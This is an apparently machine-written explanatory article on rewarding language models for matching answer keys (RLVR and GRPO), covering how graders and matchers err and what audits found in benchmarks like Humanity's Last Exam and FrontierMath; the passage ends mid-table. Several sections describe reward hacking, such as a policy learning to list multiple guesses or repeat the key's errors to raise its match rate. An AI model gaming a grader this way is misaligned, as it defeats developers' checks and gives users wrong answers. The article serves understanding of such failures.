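# Rewarding language models for matching a set of recorded truths: how the reward works and how models come to game it

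## What it means to reward a model for matching recorded truths

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models in which a program rewards answers that match a stored reference answer or pass a software test. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely in future. Developers use the method mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, but the program can also check answers against an encyclopedia or the documents that a search engine returns. Developers want true answers, but the reward measures agreement with a record, which usually, though not always, amounts to the same thing.

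### How a response comes about, and how a reward changes it

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To generate a response, a program gives the model a prompt, which contains the question and any instructions. The program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different responses, and a model that can solve a problem may do so on, say, two runs out of eight. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a way of choosing actions. Each action is a token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

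Before reinforcement learning starts, the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Its developers could continue by training it to reproduce worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own attempts, which are scored, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the tokens in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in the rest less likely. Nobody has to show the model a good solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) counts this as an advantage, because the solutions people write often leave out the checking and second thoughts that help a model reason. However, training can only strengthen responses the model already produces occasionally, since a response that is never sampled never receives a reward.

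### One question, from prompt to reward

Suppose a bag holds three red marbles and five blue ones, and someone draws two without putting the first back. What is the probability that both are red? The answer is 3/8 × 2/7, or 3/28. The prompt contains this problem and an instruction to put the final answer on the last line.

To turn a response into a reward, the developers need a truth set, a matcher and a reward formula, which together make up the grader. The truth set is the stored facts, answers or documents that count as true during training. Here it is an answer key, a truth set with one recorded answer per question, and its entry for this question is "3/28". If a typist had entered 3/23 instead, 3/23 would count as true. The matcher is the rule or model that decides whether a response agrees with the truth set. Suppose this one is crude and accepts any response whose last line contains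 the characters 3/28. The reward formula converts the matcher's verdict into a number, here 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. In much of the literature, "verifier" refers sometimes to the matcher and sometimes to the whole grader.

Now let the policy answer eight times.

| Last line of the response | In fact | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/28 | right | accepted | 1 |
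| 9/64, 3/32 or 3/28 | wrong: three guesses and no answer | accepted | 1 |
| 6/56 | right: equal to 3/28 | rejected | 0 |
| 9/64, and four more wrong values | wrong | rejected | 0 each |

The match rate is the share of responses that the grader accepts, and accuracy is the share that are true. Both are two out of eight, or 25%, but the grader misjudged two responses. It accepted the list of guesses, which is wrong (a false positive), and rejected 6/56, which is right (a false negative). The two errors cancel in the total, so a match rate equal to accuracy is weak evidence that a grader is sound.

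What counts as a grading error depends on what the designer wants to reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, then accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. Most experiments judge only whether the final answer is correct.

To test a grader, researchers need an oracle, a more trustworthy check that stands in for the truth, because the grader's own verdicts can't establish accuracy. The oracle might be a careful person or a program that calculates the value of each fraction. Researchers keep it out of training, since a policy trained against it would start to pick up the oracle's mistakes as well. When responses run to several paragraphs, a grader may split them into claims, which are single checkable statements, and match each one separately.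 Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers are in a model's training data, and a high score on the test may then reflect memory more than skill.

### The update

Most of the experiments on this kind of reward use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each response with the others that the policy gave to the same question. The result of the comparison is the response's advantage:

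advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For the eight marble responses, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each accepted response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. These figures follow the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation; dividing by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54. A reward of 10 instead of 1 would give the same results, because the numerator and denominator would both grow tenfold.

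In the basic version, every token of a response receives the response's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. So the list of three guesses gets +1.73, the same as the properly worked 3/28, and the correct 6/56 gets −0.58, the same as the wrong answers. Any bad steps in an accepted response become more probable along with the good ones.

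Two mechanisms keep the policy from changing too sharply, and neither depends on whether a response is true. With clipping, once a response's probability has moved by more than a set ratio in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further in that round brings no additional gain. A second mechanism penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty.

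With a reward of 0 or 1, the advantage depends only on p, the share of responses that the grader accepts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) for an accepted response and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a rejected one. For groups of eight, the values are as follows.

| Accepted out of eight | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
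|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A response to a hard question is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one of the eight marked correct. This is sensible if the response really is correct, but if the grader marked it correct by mistake, the mistake is reinforced just as strongly. On hard questions, the policy also produces few correct responses to compete with the false positive. When all eight responses get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

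Mroueh also proved that repeated rounds of GRPO raise the acceptance rate above its starting level. The proof leaves out clipping and assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum, but its formula gives a rough sense of the size of the effect. With a starting rate of 25% and β set to 1, a very heavy penalty, the rate rises to 77% after one round and levels off at about 81%. Real runs use far weaker penalties, such as 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and at those settings the formula gives a final rate of nearly 100%.

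Mroueh calls the rising quantity the "probability of success", but in the proof success means only that the reward was 1. As Gupta and Joshi observe, the analysis holds for any binary reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. If the policy in the marble example drifted toward listing several guesses on the last line of every response, its match rate could climb toward 100% while its accuracy fell toward zero.

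### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

That drift would be a case of reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. The model need not intend it, because when the grader accepts a habit that appeared by chance, the update makes that habit more common.

A false positive is an exploitable error if the policy can learn to trigger it at will. Listing guesses is an exploitable error because it earns reward on any question where the recorded answer is among the likely candidates. A misprint in the answer key rewards one wrong answer to one question, so a policy has little to gain from it elsewhere. Gupta and Joshi add that, in practice, the policy must produce the behavior that triggers an error often enough for training to reinforce it.

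In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She credited the law to an earlier chapter by Keith Hoskin. RLVR turns the match rate, a measure of accuracy, into a target. The adage doesn't specify how quickly the measure fails, or in which of several ways.

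### Where the reward came from and why developers like it

Before RLVR, rewards usually came from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. GRPO was first used with a trained reward model, which scored 64 sampled responses per question in *DeepSeekMath*.

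The name RLVR dates from November 2024, when *Tulu 3* (2024) set out a full training recipe for a family of open models. In the last stage, the developers replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, half of them school and competition mathematics problems with recorded answers and half instructions with constraints that a program could check. *Tulu 3* presents the method as a simplification of earlier work and credits a 2024 predecessor with doing the same for mathematics alone. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8.

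Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous. It used GRPO to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without worked solutions, rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a prescribed format. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The set-up has changed little since. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still gives a reward of 1 if a response is equivalent to the recorded answer and 0 otherwise, and feeds the result into the same formula.

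Low cost is a large part of the appeal. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, which makes about 5.3 million responses to grade. No team of human markers could grade that many in the time, but a program that compares short strings can do it for almost nothing, and the same answer key can be reused on every pass through the questions.

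Developers were also drawn to this reward because they thought it was hard to game. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. Mroueh describes verifiable rewards as "thought to be less prone to reward hacking" than learned ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a paper that goes further and calls exact matching unhackable.

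Fixed rules are probably harder to game than reward models, at least in mathematics, because a rule has fewer unexpected flaws to exploit than a neural network. But they were never "unhackable", and there were signs of this from the start. When the Tülu developers weakened the KL penalty, letting the policy move further from its starting point, average benchmark scores mostly fell. They also documented over-optimisation on prompts with checkable constraints, where the reward came from fixed rules rather than a reward model.

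## The truth set and its errors

A fixed rule can only check whether a response agrees with a record, and records contain mistakes. The number of mistakes depends on what kind of record the developers use and how they filled it.

### Four kinds of truth set

Most RLVR runs use an answer key. Its entries come from textbooks, competition organisers, paid annotators or other language models. Some are false from the start, because someone miscalculated, mistyped or copied the solution to a different version of the problem. Others go out of date, as the holder of a world record does. Careful question-writing avoids much of this. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a set of factual questions that admits only facts that stay the same, such as the capital of France, or that carry a date, such as who was US president in 1995. (Even the first sort is slightly optimistic, since countries do occasionally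 move their capitals.)

An encyclopedia stores articles, so a grader has to find the relevant passage before comparing it with the model's answer. A knowledge graph stores similar information as separate statements in a fixed form, such as "Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw", which a program can look up directly. Both cover far more than an answer key, but unevenly, since famous people have long entries and most people have none. If developers train against a saved copy, it goes out of date as the facts change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* requires Wikipedia to support every answer, because the test measures recall and models have probably seen Wikipedia in training. That is reasonable for a memory test, but a model that learned a mistake from Wikipedia would get credit for repeating it, and the error could go unnoticed.

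A grader that uses live web search doesn't need a truth set compiled in advance. It sends a query to a search engine and treats the returned pages as evidence. This mostly solves the problem of outdated records, but the evidence depends on the wording of the query and that day's search ranking, so the same response might earn 1 one day and 0 another. Pages that agree may also have all copied the same source. For long answers, the choice of evidence source can change the score.

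A citation index, such as Crossref or OpenAlex, stores authors, titles, dates, identifiers and citation links between works. Graders use it mainly to catch invented references. When mathematicians tried a Google model for Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, the model cited some sources that did not exist and others that did not contain the results it attributed to them. A grader can use an index to detect a nonexistent paper, but not to check whether a real paper contains a given theorem. A policy rewarded only for citing real papers could therefore attach them to unrelated claims without losing any reward. Indexes also miss many books and theses, so a missing record doesn't prove that a reference is fake.

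### When a missing statement counts as false

That last problem comes from what database theory calls the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1978. Under this assumption, a statement is false if the database neither contains it nor implies it. This works well for a railway timetable, since a train that isn't listed doesn't run. It works badly for a knowledge graph, which may list only two of a composer's three children. A response that correctly names the third would then be marked wrong. The alternative, the open-world assumption, treats a missing statement as unknown, but a grader that gives only 1 or 0 has no score for "unknown".

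An answer key is the strictest kind of truth set, since it holds one answer per question and every other answer is marked wrong. If the key lists only 23 for a prime number between 20 and 30, the correct answer 29 is marked wrong. A less obvious example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. One question is about the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, but a city is several kilometres wide and has no single longitude. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of the set, replaced such entries with ranges, in this case 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees. Making this change for all the numerical questions, with the questions and model unchanged, raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions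 answered correctly.

They also found entries with the wrong precision, where the question asked for a month and year and the key gave a full date, or the other way round. Training on mismatches like these teaches a model to give correct answers in whatever form the key records. This is harmless for questions about primes, but on a question about what caused a war, it would teach the model to name one cause and leave out the rest.

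### What gets into the record

Developers usually leave out awkward questions, which avoids many of these problems. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, which is limited to short questions because they are far easier to grade. The paper leaves open whether a model that improves on these questions also becomes more accurate in long answers. According to *HalluLens* (2025), each SimpleQA question had to have a single answer that was supported by evidence and would not change over time.

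Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, applies similar rules to expert knowledge. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the contributors, explains that the organisers kept answers short for automatic grading and barred open-ended questions and subjective interpretations. In mathematics, the need for automatic grading favours problems with numerical answers over proofs, which call for somewhat different skills. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by someone who helped to select problems for mathematics competitions, says that creative problems with numerical answers are surprisingly hard to write.

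Some questions are included or dropped for reasons unrelated to grading. Haas and colleagues dropped 809 questions, 30% of those left at that stage, because the websites behind the answers had opted out of certain uses by AI companies. The original SimpleQA also contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because an annotator had found an easy way to produce questions. These choices don't make any entry false, but they do determine which facts a model is rewarded for. A model trained on such a set gets plenty of practice at dates and names but none at weighing evidence.

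Contested claims are harder to handle, because leaving them out is also a choice. A question can make such a claim checkable by naming the authority to follow. One item in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Psalms "based on the latest research" on one tradition of pronunciation, and names four of the scholars who did that research. The answer can then be checked against their published work, provided those scholars agree. But the question-writer has decided whose view counts, and a model trained on enough such items may learn to give that view even when the question doesn't name the scholars.

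The stakes are low for Biblical Hebrew but higher for borders, casualty figures or the safety of a medicine. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warned in *Truthful AI* (2021) that political interests could capture the mechanisms for judging whether AI systems are truthful, and that censorship and propaganda could follow. They were writing about standards for AI systems in general, but the concern applies at least as strongly to a training set. Whoever fills in the truth set has the same kind of influence with less scrutiny, because users see the model's answers but rarely the truth set itself.

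### What audits have found

Most published audits cover test sets. Training sets usually get less attention, so their error rates may well be higher.

Selecting questions that models fail can raise the error rate of a truth set. Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models failed it. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong recorded answer, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. A correct answer doesn't match a wrong recorded one, so a faulty question passes the filter unless a model happens to make the same mistake. If all 50 pass, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

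Human experts reviewed the surviving questions, but they spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. The audit found that published research contradicted about 29% of the recorded answers and supported about half, while about 20% depended on interpretation, as Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*. Ríos attributes the errors to how the organisers selected questions. Scientific papers also contain errors, so a contradiction doesn't prove the exam wrong, but bad papers are unlikely to explain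 most of the 29%.

A later check of the whole exam had worse results. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passed 668 of the 2,500 items as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved, some of them because experts could not agree. Many repairs were to the question rather than the answer, such as adding a missing condition, clarifying an ambiguous phrase or correcting a symbol that changed the meaning. The average accuracy of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 points on the corrected exam, and by 30 to 40 points on items where the question or the answer had been wrong. Some of that gain may overstate the models' ability, since Zhai and colleagues also used models to help decide which items were sound. Even so, models had clearly been losing marks for many good answers on the original exam.

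SimpleQA did better, at least on the errors that Haas and colleagues looked for. They compared its recorded answers with the original reference pages and with what several search-equipped models found. Of the 1,218 questions that reached this stage, they removed 145 (12%), of which 101 were ambiguous or had sources that supported different answers, and 44 had numerical sources that differed by over 5%. They corrected other entries where they could. The 1,218 were not a random sample, because at earlier stages Haas and colleagues had preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong, which tends to keep faulty entries for the reason given above.

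The most striking revision was to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random subsample found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reported a faulty grader for one of the hardest problems and faulty statements in another and in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly solved the sample problem as written, but its author had meant to set a different problem. In May an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human review, the group released a second version on June 12. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of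 350, or 42%, which is about eight times the earlier estimate. Many of the errors were probably found only because AI systems had become good enough to help look for them.

Datasets for programming and step-by-step mathematics also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments of individual steps in mathematical solutions.

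Errors like these have a limited effect on comparisons between models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model scores higher on the new FrontierMath, but the rankings are similar. Presumably, the models had all been losing marks on the same faulty problems. The errors do more harm in training, where a model is rewarded for matching the faulty entries.

### A model more accurate than its key

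Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and the answer key is right on 92%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, and that when both are wrong, their answers differ. Every question then falls into one of four groups.

| | Key right (92%) | Key wrong (8%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right (95%)** | 87.4%: match | 7.6%: mismatch |
| **Model wrong (5%)** | 4.6%: mismatch | 0.4%: mismatch |

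The match rate is 87.4%, so the model's answer differs from the key on 12.6% of questions. The model was right and the key was wrong on 7.6% of questions, or about 60% of the mismatches, so most of the answers the grader rejects are correct. A perfect model would score only 92%, while a model that learned to reproduce the key entry by entry would score 100% even though its accuracy would have fallen from 95% to 92%. Any match rate above 92% means that the model is repeating some of the key's mistakes.

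The same key would work reasonably well for training a weaker model. If the model were right on 60% of questions, only about 11% of mismatches would be right answers marked wrong. So a key that works well at the start of training can become a source of error as the model improves, even if none of its entries change.

The model learns a wrong entry in the answer key only if at least one of its sampled responses matches that entry. When exactly one does, GRPO strongly reinforces it. The model is therefore less likely to learn the key's errors when they are independent of its own. A key that a language model wrote, or that repeats a popular misconception, will contain mistakes that the model being trained is inclined to make.

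### What wrong labels do to training

Shao and colleagues trained a model on labels that were supposed to be all wrong, but some were right. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model came within 5% of the same model trained on correct labels, which made label errors seem hardly to matter. The labels were answers by the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had failed to match the answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, read 20 of them and found that 8 were right. In some cases the problem had several valid answers and the key held only one, so the closed-world assumption made the others count as wrong. In other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

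They then checked the whole set in four steps. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its recorded answer and listed every correct answer it could find. A symbolic checker compared the "wrong" labels with these lists. GPT-5 searched the labels that still looked wrong for equivalent answers the symbolic checker had missed. Finally, Zhu and Kang inspected 100 decisions by hand, added the kinds of error they found to GPT-5's instructions, and reran the judging step on a fresh sample. The last 100 decisions contained no errors, so the judge's true error rate is below 3% with 95% confidence.

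This removed 16.4% of the labels, 9.0% because the key had been incomplete and the rest because of failed comparisons, and left 12,769 problems. Zhu and Kang say that "at least 16%" of the labels were right. I read that more as an estimate than a floor, because GPT-5 Pro may have listed some wrong answers as correct, so a few of the removed labels may really have been wrong. Removing them doesn't harm the experiment, since it only makes the set smaller.

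The earlier result did not hold with the cleaned labels. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, once on correct labels and once on wrong ones. The model trained on wrong labels scored lower than the other by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 points on problems from the American competition AIME, and 8.5 points on problems from another, AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the requested box, so any gain over its starting point probably came from learning the format. When it had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

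Anyone watching only the match rate would have thought the worse run was far better. The reward was on average 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because the wrong labels were the model's own typical mistakes, which it easily repeated.

Zhu and Kang also tried labels unrelated to the question, such as a random integer from 1 to 1,000. Accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, even though they stopped training early to limit the collapse. One likely reason is that the model almost never matched such a label except by luck. With 16 responses per question, a single lucky match gets an advantage of +3.87, whatever the reasoning behind it. Random labels differ in this respect from randomly flipped rewards, which many models tolerate fairly well.

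Changing the algorithm helped little. Zhu and Kang tested five variants of GRPO, including one designed for noisy rewards, which they gave the true noise rate. When half the labels were wrong, all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct labels.

No real answer key is entirely wrong, so the most important result for practice comes from BIRD, a set of English questions paired with database queries meant to answer them. The grader runs the model's query and the recorded one and compares the results. Zhu and Kang had 600 training items reviewed by one researcher who proposed corrections, a second who checked them, and a third who stepped in when the two disagreed. The review corrected 372 items, or 62%. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions, and tested them on a separate set whose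 errors others had already fixed. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected one.

BIRD's answer key has unusually many errors, and one with fewer should do less harm. In the mathematics experiment, making 10% of the labels wrong lowered performance by 1.5 points.

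## How an answer is compared with the truth set

A grader can score a response incorrectly even when the answer key has no errors, because the matcher has to recognise the recorded answer in whatever form the policy writes it. For short answers, developers mostly use fixed rules or a second language model as the matcher, though a few newer methods have no matcher. Fixed rules tend to reject correct answers, while accepting wrong answers is more common with language models.

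### Exact matching

Before a rule can compare an answer with the truth set, a program has to extract the answer from the response. Developers usually tell the policy to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box in LaTeX (the standard typesetting language for mathematics), and the program copies whatever is there. According to Gupta and Joshi, changing only the extraction method can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

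The simplest matcher returns 1 if the extracted answer and the recorded answer are identical strings, and 0 otherwise. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects "Warsaw, Poland" when the recorded answer is "Warsaw".

Exact matching is tolerable for whole numbers and multiple-choice letters but much worse for phrases. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) took college exam questions from 48 subjects, removed the multiple-choice options, and used an exact-match reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they increased the training set from 20,000 questions to 100,000, accuracy on separate test questions fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. When a language model judged the matches instead, the same increase raised accuracy from 30.8% to 35.0%. More data may have hurt exact-match training because it gave the trained model more practice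 at guessing the answer key's wording.

### Rules that recognise equivalent answers

Better rules first normalise both answers, for example by deleting spaces and writing all fractions the same way. Some then convert each answer into a mathematical expression and use algebra software to check whether the two are equal, so 6/56 matches 3/28. The output is still 1 or 0.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on a strong 32-billion-parameter model's answers to questions from four mathematics training sets. They judged the checkers against GPT-4o, which agreed closely with two human annotators. They measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts. Precision was at least 0.99 on every set. Average recall was 0.86 for a checker that mostly compares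 strings, and 0.92 and 0.93 for two that interpret LaTeX. On general science questions, precision stayed at 0.98 or above, but recall was only 0.35 to 0.58.

In one case the key gave an angle as π/4 and the model answered 45°. In another, the key used the symbol for the number of ways to choose four things from n, and the model wrote out the formula. A programmer could add a rule to match each pair, but there will always be other equivalent forms.

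Recall was lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex questions that only those models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. As with a faulty key, right answers also make up a larger share of rejections as the policy improves. If a policy is right 90% of the time and recall is 0.93, the checker wrongly rejects 6.3% of all responses and rightly rejects about 10%, so nearly four in ten rejections are mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses that found a similar share, 38.5%, were right.

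False negatives also waste questions, because the policy learns nothing from a question if the checker rejects the only right response in the group. *TinyV* (2025) used a language model to recheck responses that a rule checker had scored during GRPO training. The language model marked every response wrong on fewer questions than the rule checker did, especially early in training.

Many false negatives come from formatting rather than difficult mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of these were settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on about half of the rewrites. In the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and the checker would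 accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

Models don't produce every kind of rewrite equally often, so the worst configuration would not necessarily reject nearly half of a real model's right answers. Xin also scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it was meant to handle, so the percentages don't rank the checkers exactly. They still show how much a checker's results can depend on a setting that research papers rarely report.

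One of the four checkers crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of the rewrites but accepted all the others. It also accepted some wrong answers, because it treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. That tolerance is sensible for rounded decimals but not for exact whole numbers, such as the answer to a counting problem. When Xin gave the checker answers that were off by one, it rejected all of them for reference answers below 10,000 and accepted all of them for reference answers of 10,000 or more.

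### A language model as the matcher

A language model used as the matcher can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without a special rule. It usually receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, along with an instruction to decide whether the two answers agree. If the question is how many hours something took, "3" and "180 minutes" agree, but the matcher can't determine this from the answers alone.

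Su and colleagues show the matcher only the last line of the response and require it to output 1 or 0. They also tried a soft reward, which uses the probabilities that the matcher gives to those two outputs:

reward = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

If the matcher gives "correct" only slightly more probability than "incorrect", the soft reward might be 0.6 instead of 1. On the exam questions, with a 72-billion-parameter matcher and a simpler training algorithm than GRPO, the policy reached 30.3% with soft rewards, 26.6% with binary rewards and 24.2% with exact matching. Training needed a good enough matcher, however. With an off-the-shelf 7-billion-parameter matcher, the policy ended at 10.9%, below the 15.0% it had scored before training. The small model often gave low probabilities to correct answers.

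The gains may be smaller than they appear. The 72-billion-parameter model also graded the test, so policies trained against it may have learned which answers it tends to accept as well as the subject matter. Its grades agreed well with those of human annotators, but on a sample of only 500 answers. When Su and colleagues tested policies on other benchmarks, those trained with soft rewards from a specially trained 7-billion-parameter matcher beat those trained with exact matching by a smaller margin, 1.0 point in mathematics and 2.3 points in general reasoning.

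Language-model matchers tend to err by accepting wrong responses. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, in which a language-model matcher accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule checker accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

The figures from Huang and colleagues look much better, with precision of at least 0.94 for every language-model matcher they tested on mathematics, but precision depends on how often the policy is right. If 95% of responses are right, even a matcher with Cai's error rates has a precision of 0.98, because it has few wrong responses to accept. The same matcher would do far more damage on hard questions, where most responses are wrong.

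Some models are too strict. One small reasoning model in the tests by Huang and colleagues accepted only 72% to 78% of right answers, fewer than the rules did, apparently because it overthought simple cases. Gupta and Joshi mention another that rejected 39.2% of right responses and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. *VerifyBench*, a human-labelled test set for matchers, found that larger models do well on standard cases but that every system has substantial room for improvement on hard ones.

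### Rewarding the probability of the recorded answer

Some methods drop the matcher and use the policy's own probabilities. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which lets the policy write its reasoning, stops it before the final answer, and inserts the recorded answer. The reward is the probability the policy assigns to that answer given its reasoning.

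This follows from exact matching. Suppose that after some reasoning about the marbles, the policy would write 3/28 with probability 0.6, the equally correct 6/56 with probability 0.3, and something wrong with probability 0.1. An exact matcher gives 1 for the first and 0 for the rest, so the expected reward is 0.6. VeriFree uses this probability directly as the reward. The average reward is the same, but the reward no longer depends on which answer the policy draws, so the training signal is less noisy.

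VeriFree also trains the policy to write the recorded answer after its reasoning, and weights this training by the same probability. If the reasoning leads to "7 apples" but the recorded answer is 6, the weight is small, so the example does little to train the policy to write answers that contradict its reasoning.

Like exact matching, the method gives no credit for a correct answer written differently from the reference. In the marble example, the policy would be right 90% of the time, but the reward is only 0.6 because 6/56 earns nothing. Zhou and colleagues trained only on answers of fewer than seven tokens, and scores improved only slightly when they added equivalent answers to a mathematics training set, so the weakness may not matter much for short answers. Longer answers can be phrased in more ways, and the probability of the reference answer shrinks with every token. If each token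 has a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer gets a reward of 0.53 and a fifty-token answer gets 0.005.

Within that limit, VeriFree did about as well as a trained language-model matcher, without having to run one. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% using the matcher. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the matcher.

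A related method, RLPR, averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, so long answers don't automatically score near zero. Gupta and Joshi report roughly the chance that each method scores a right response above a wrong one on general questions. It was about 0.90 for RLPR, 0.69 for a language-model matcher and 0.61 for a rule, where random scoring would get 0.5. RLPR still gives correct paraphrases too little credit.

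### What random errors do to learning

Suppose a matcher makes its errors at random. It accepts each wrong response with probability FPR (the false positive rate) and rejects each right one with probability FNR (the false negative rate). A wrong response then earns FPR on average, and a right one earns 1 − FNR. If the true reward is 0 for a wrong response and 1 for a right one, a single formula covers both:

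expected reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × true reward

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. The FPR at the front is the same for every response, so it cancels, and what remains is the true difference between right and wrong multiplied by

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect matcher and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses at the same rate. In the MATH-500 comparison, J is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.90 for the rule and 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.50 for the language model.

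GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of a right response exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by this standard deviation. The table applies this formula to the two matchers, assuming for simplicity that error rates are the same at every level of difficulty.

| Matcher | J | Gap when 1 response in 8 is right | Gap when 4 in 8 are right | Gap when 7 in 8 are right |
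|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 3.02 | 2.00 | 3.02 |
| Rule | 0.90 | 2.84 | 1.80 | 2.18 |
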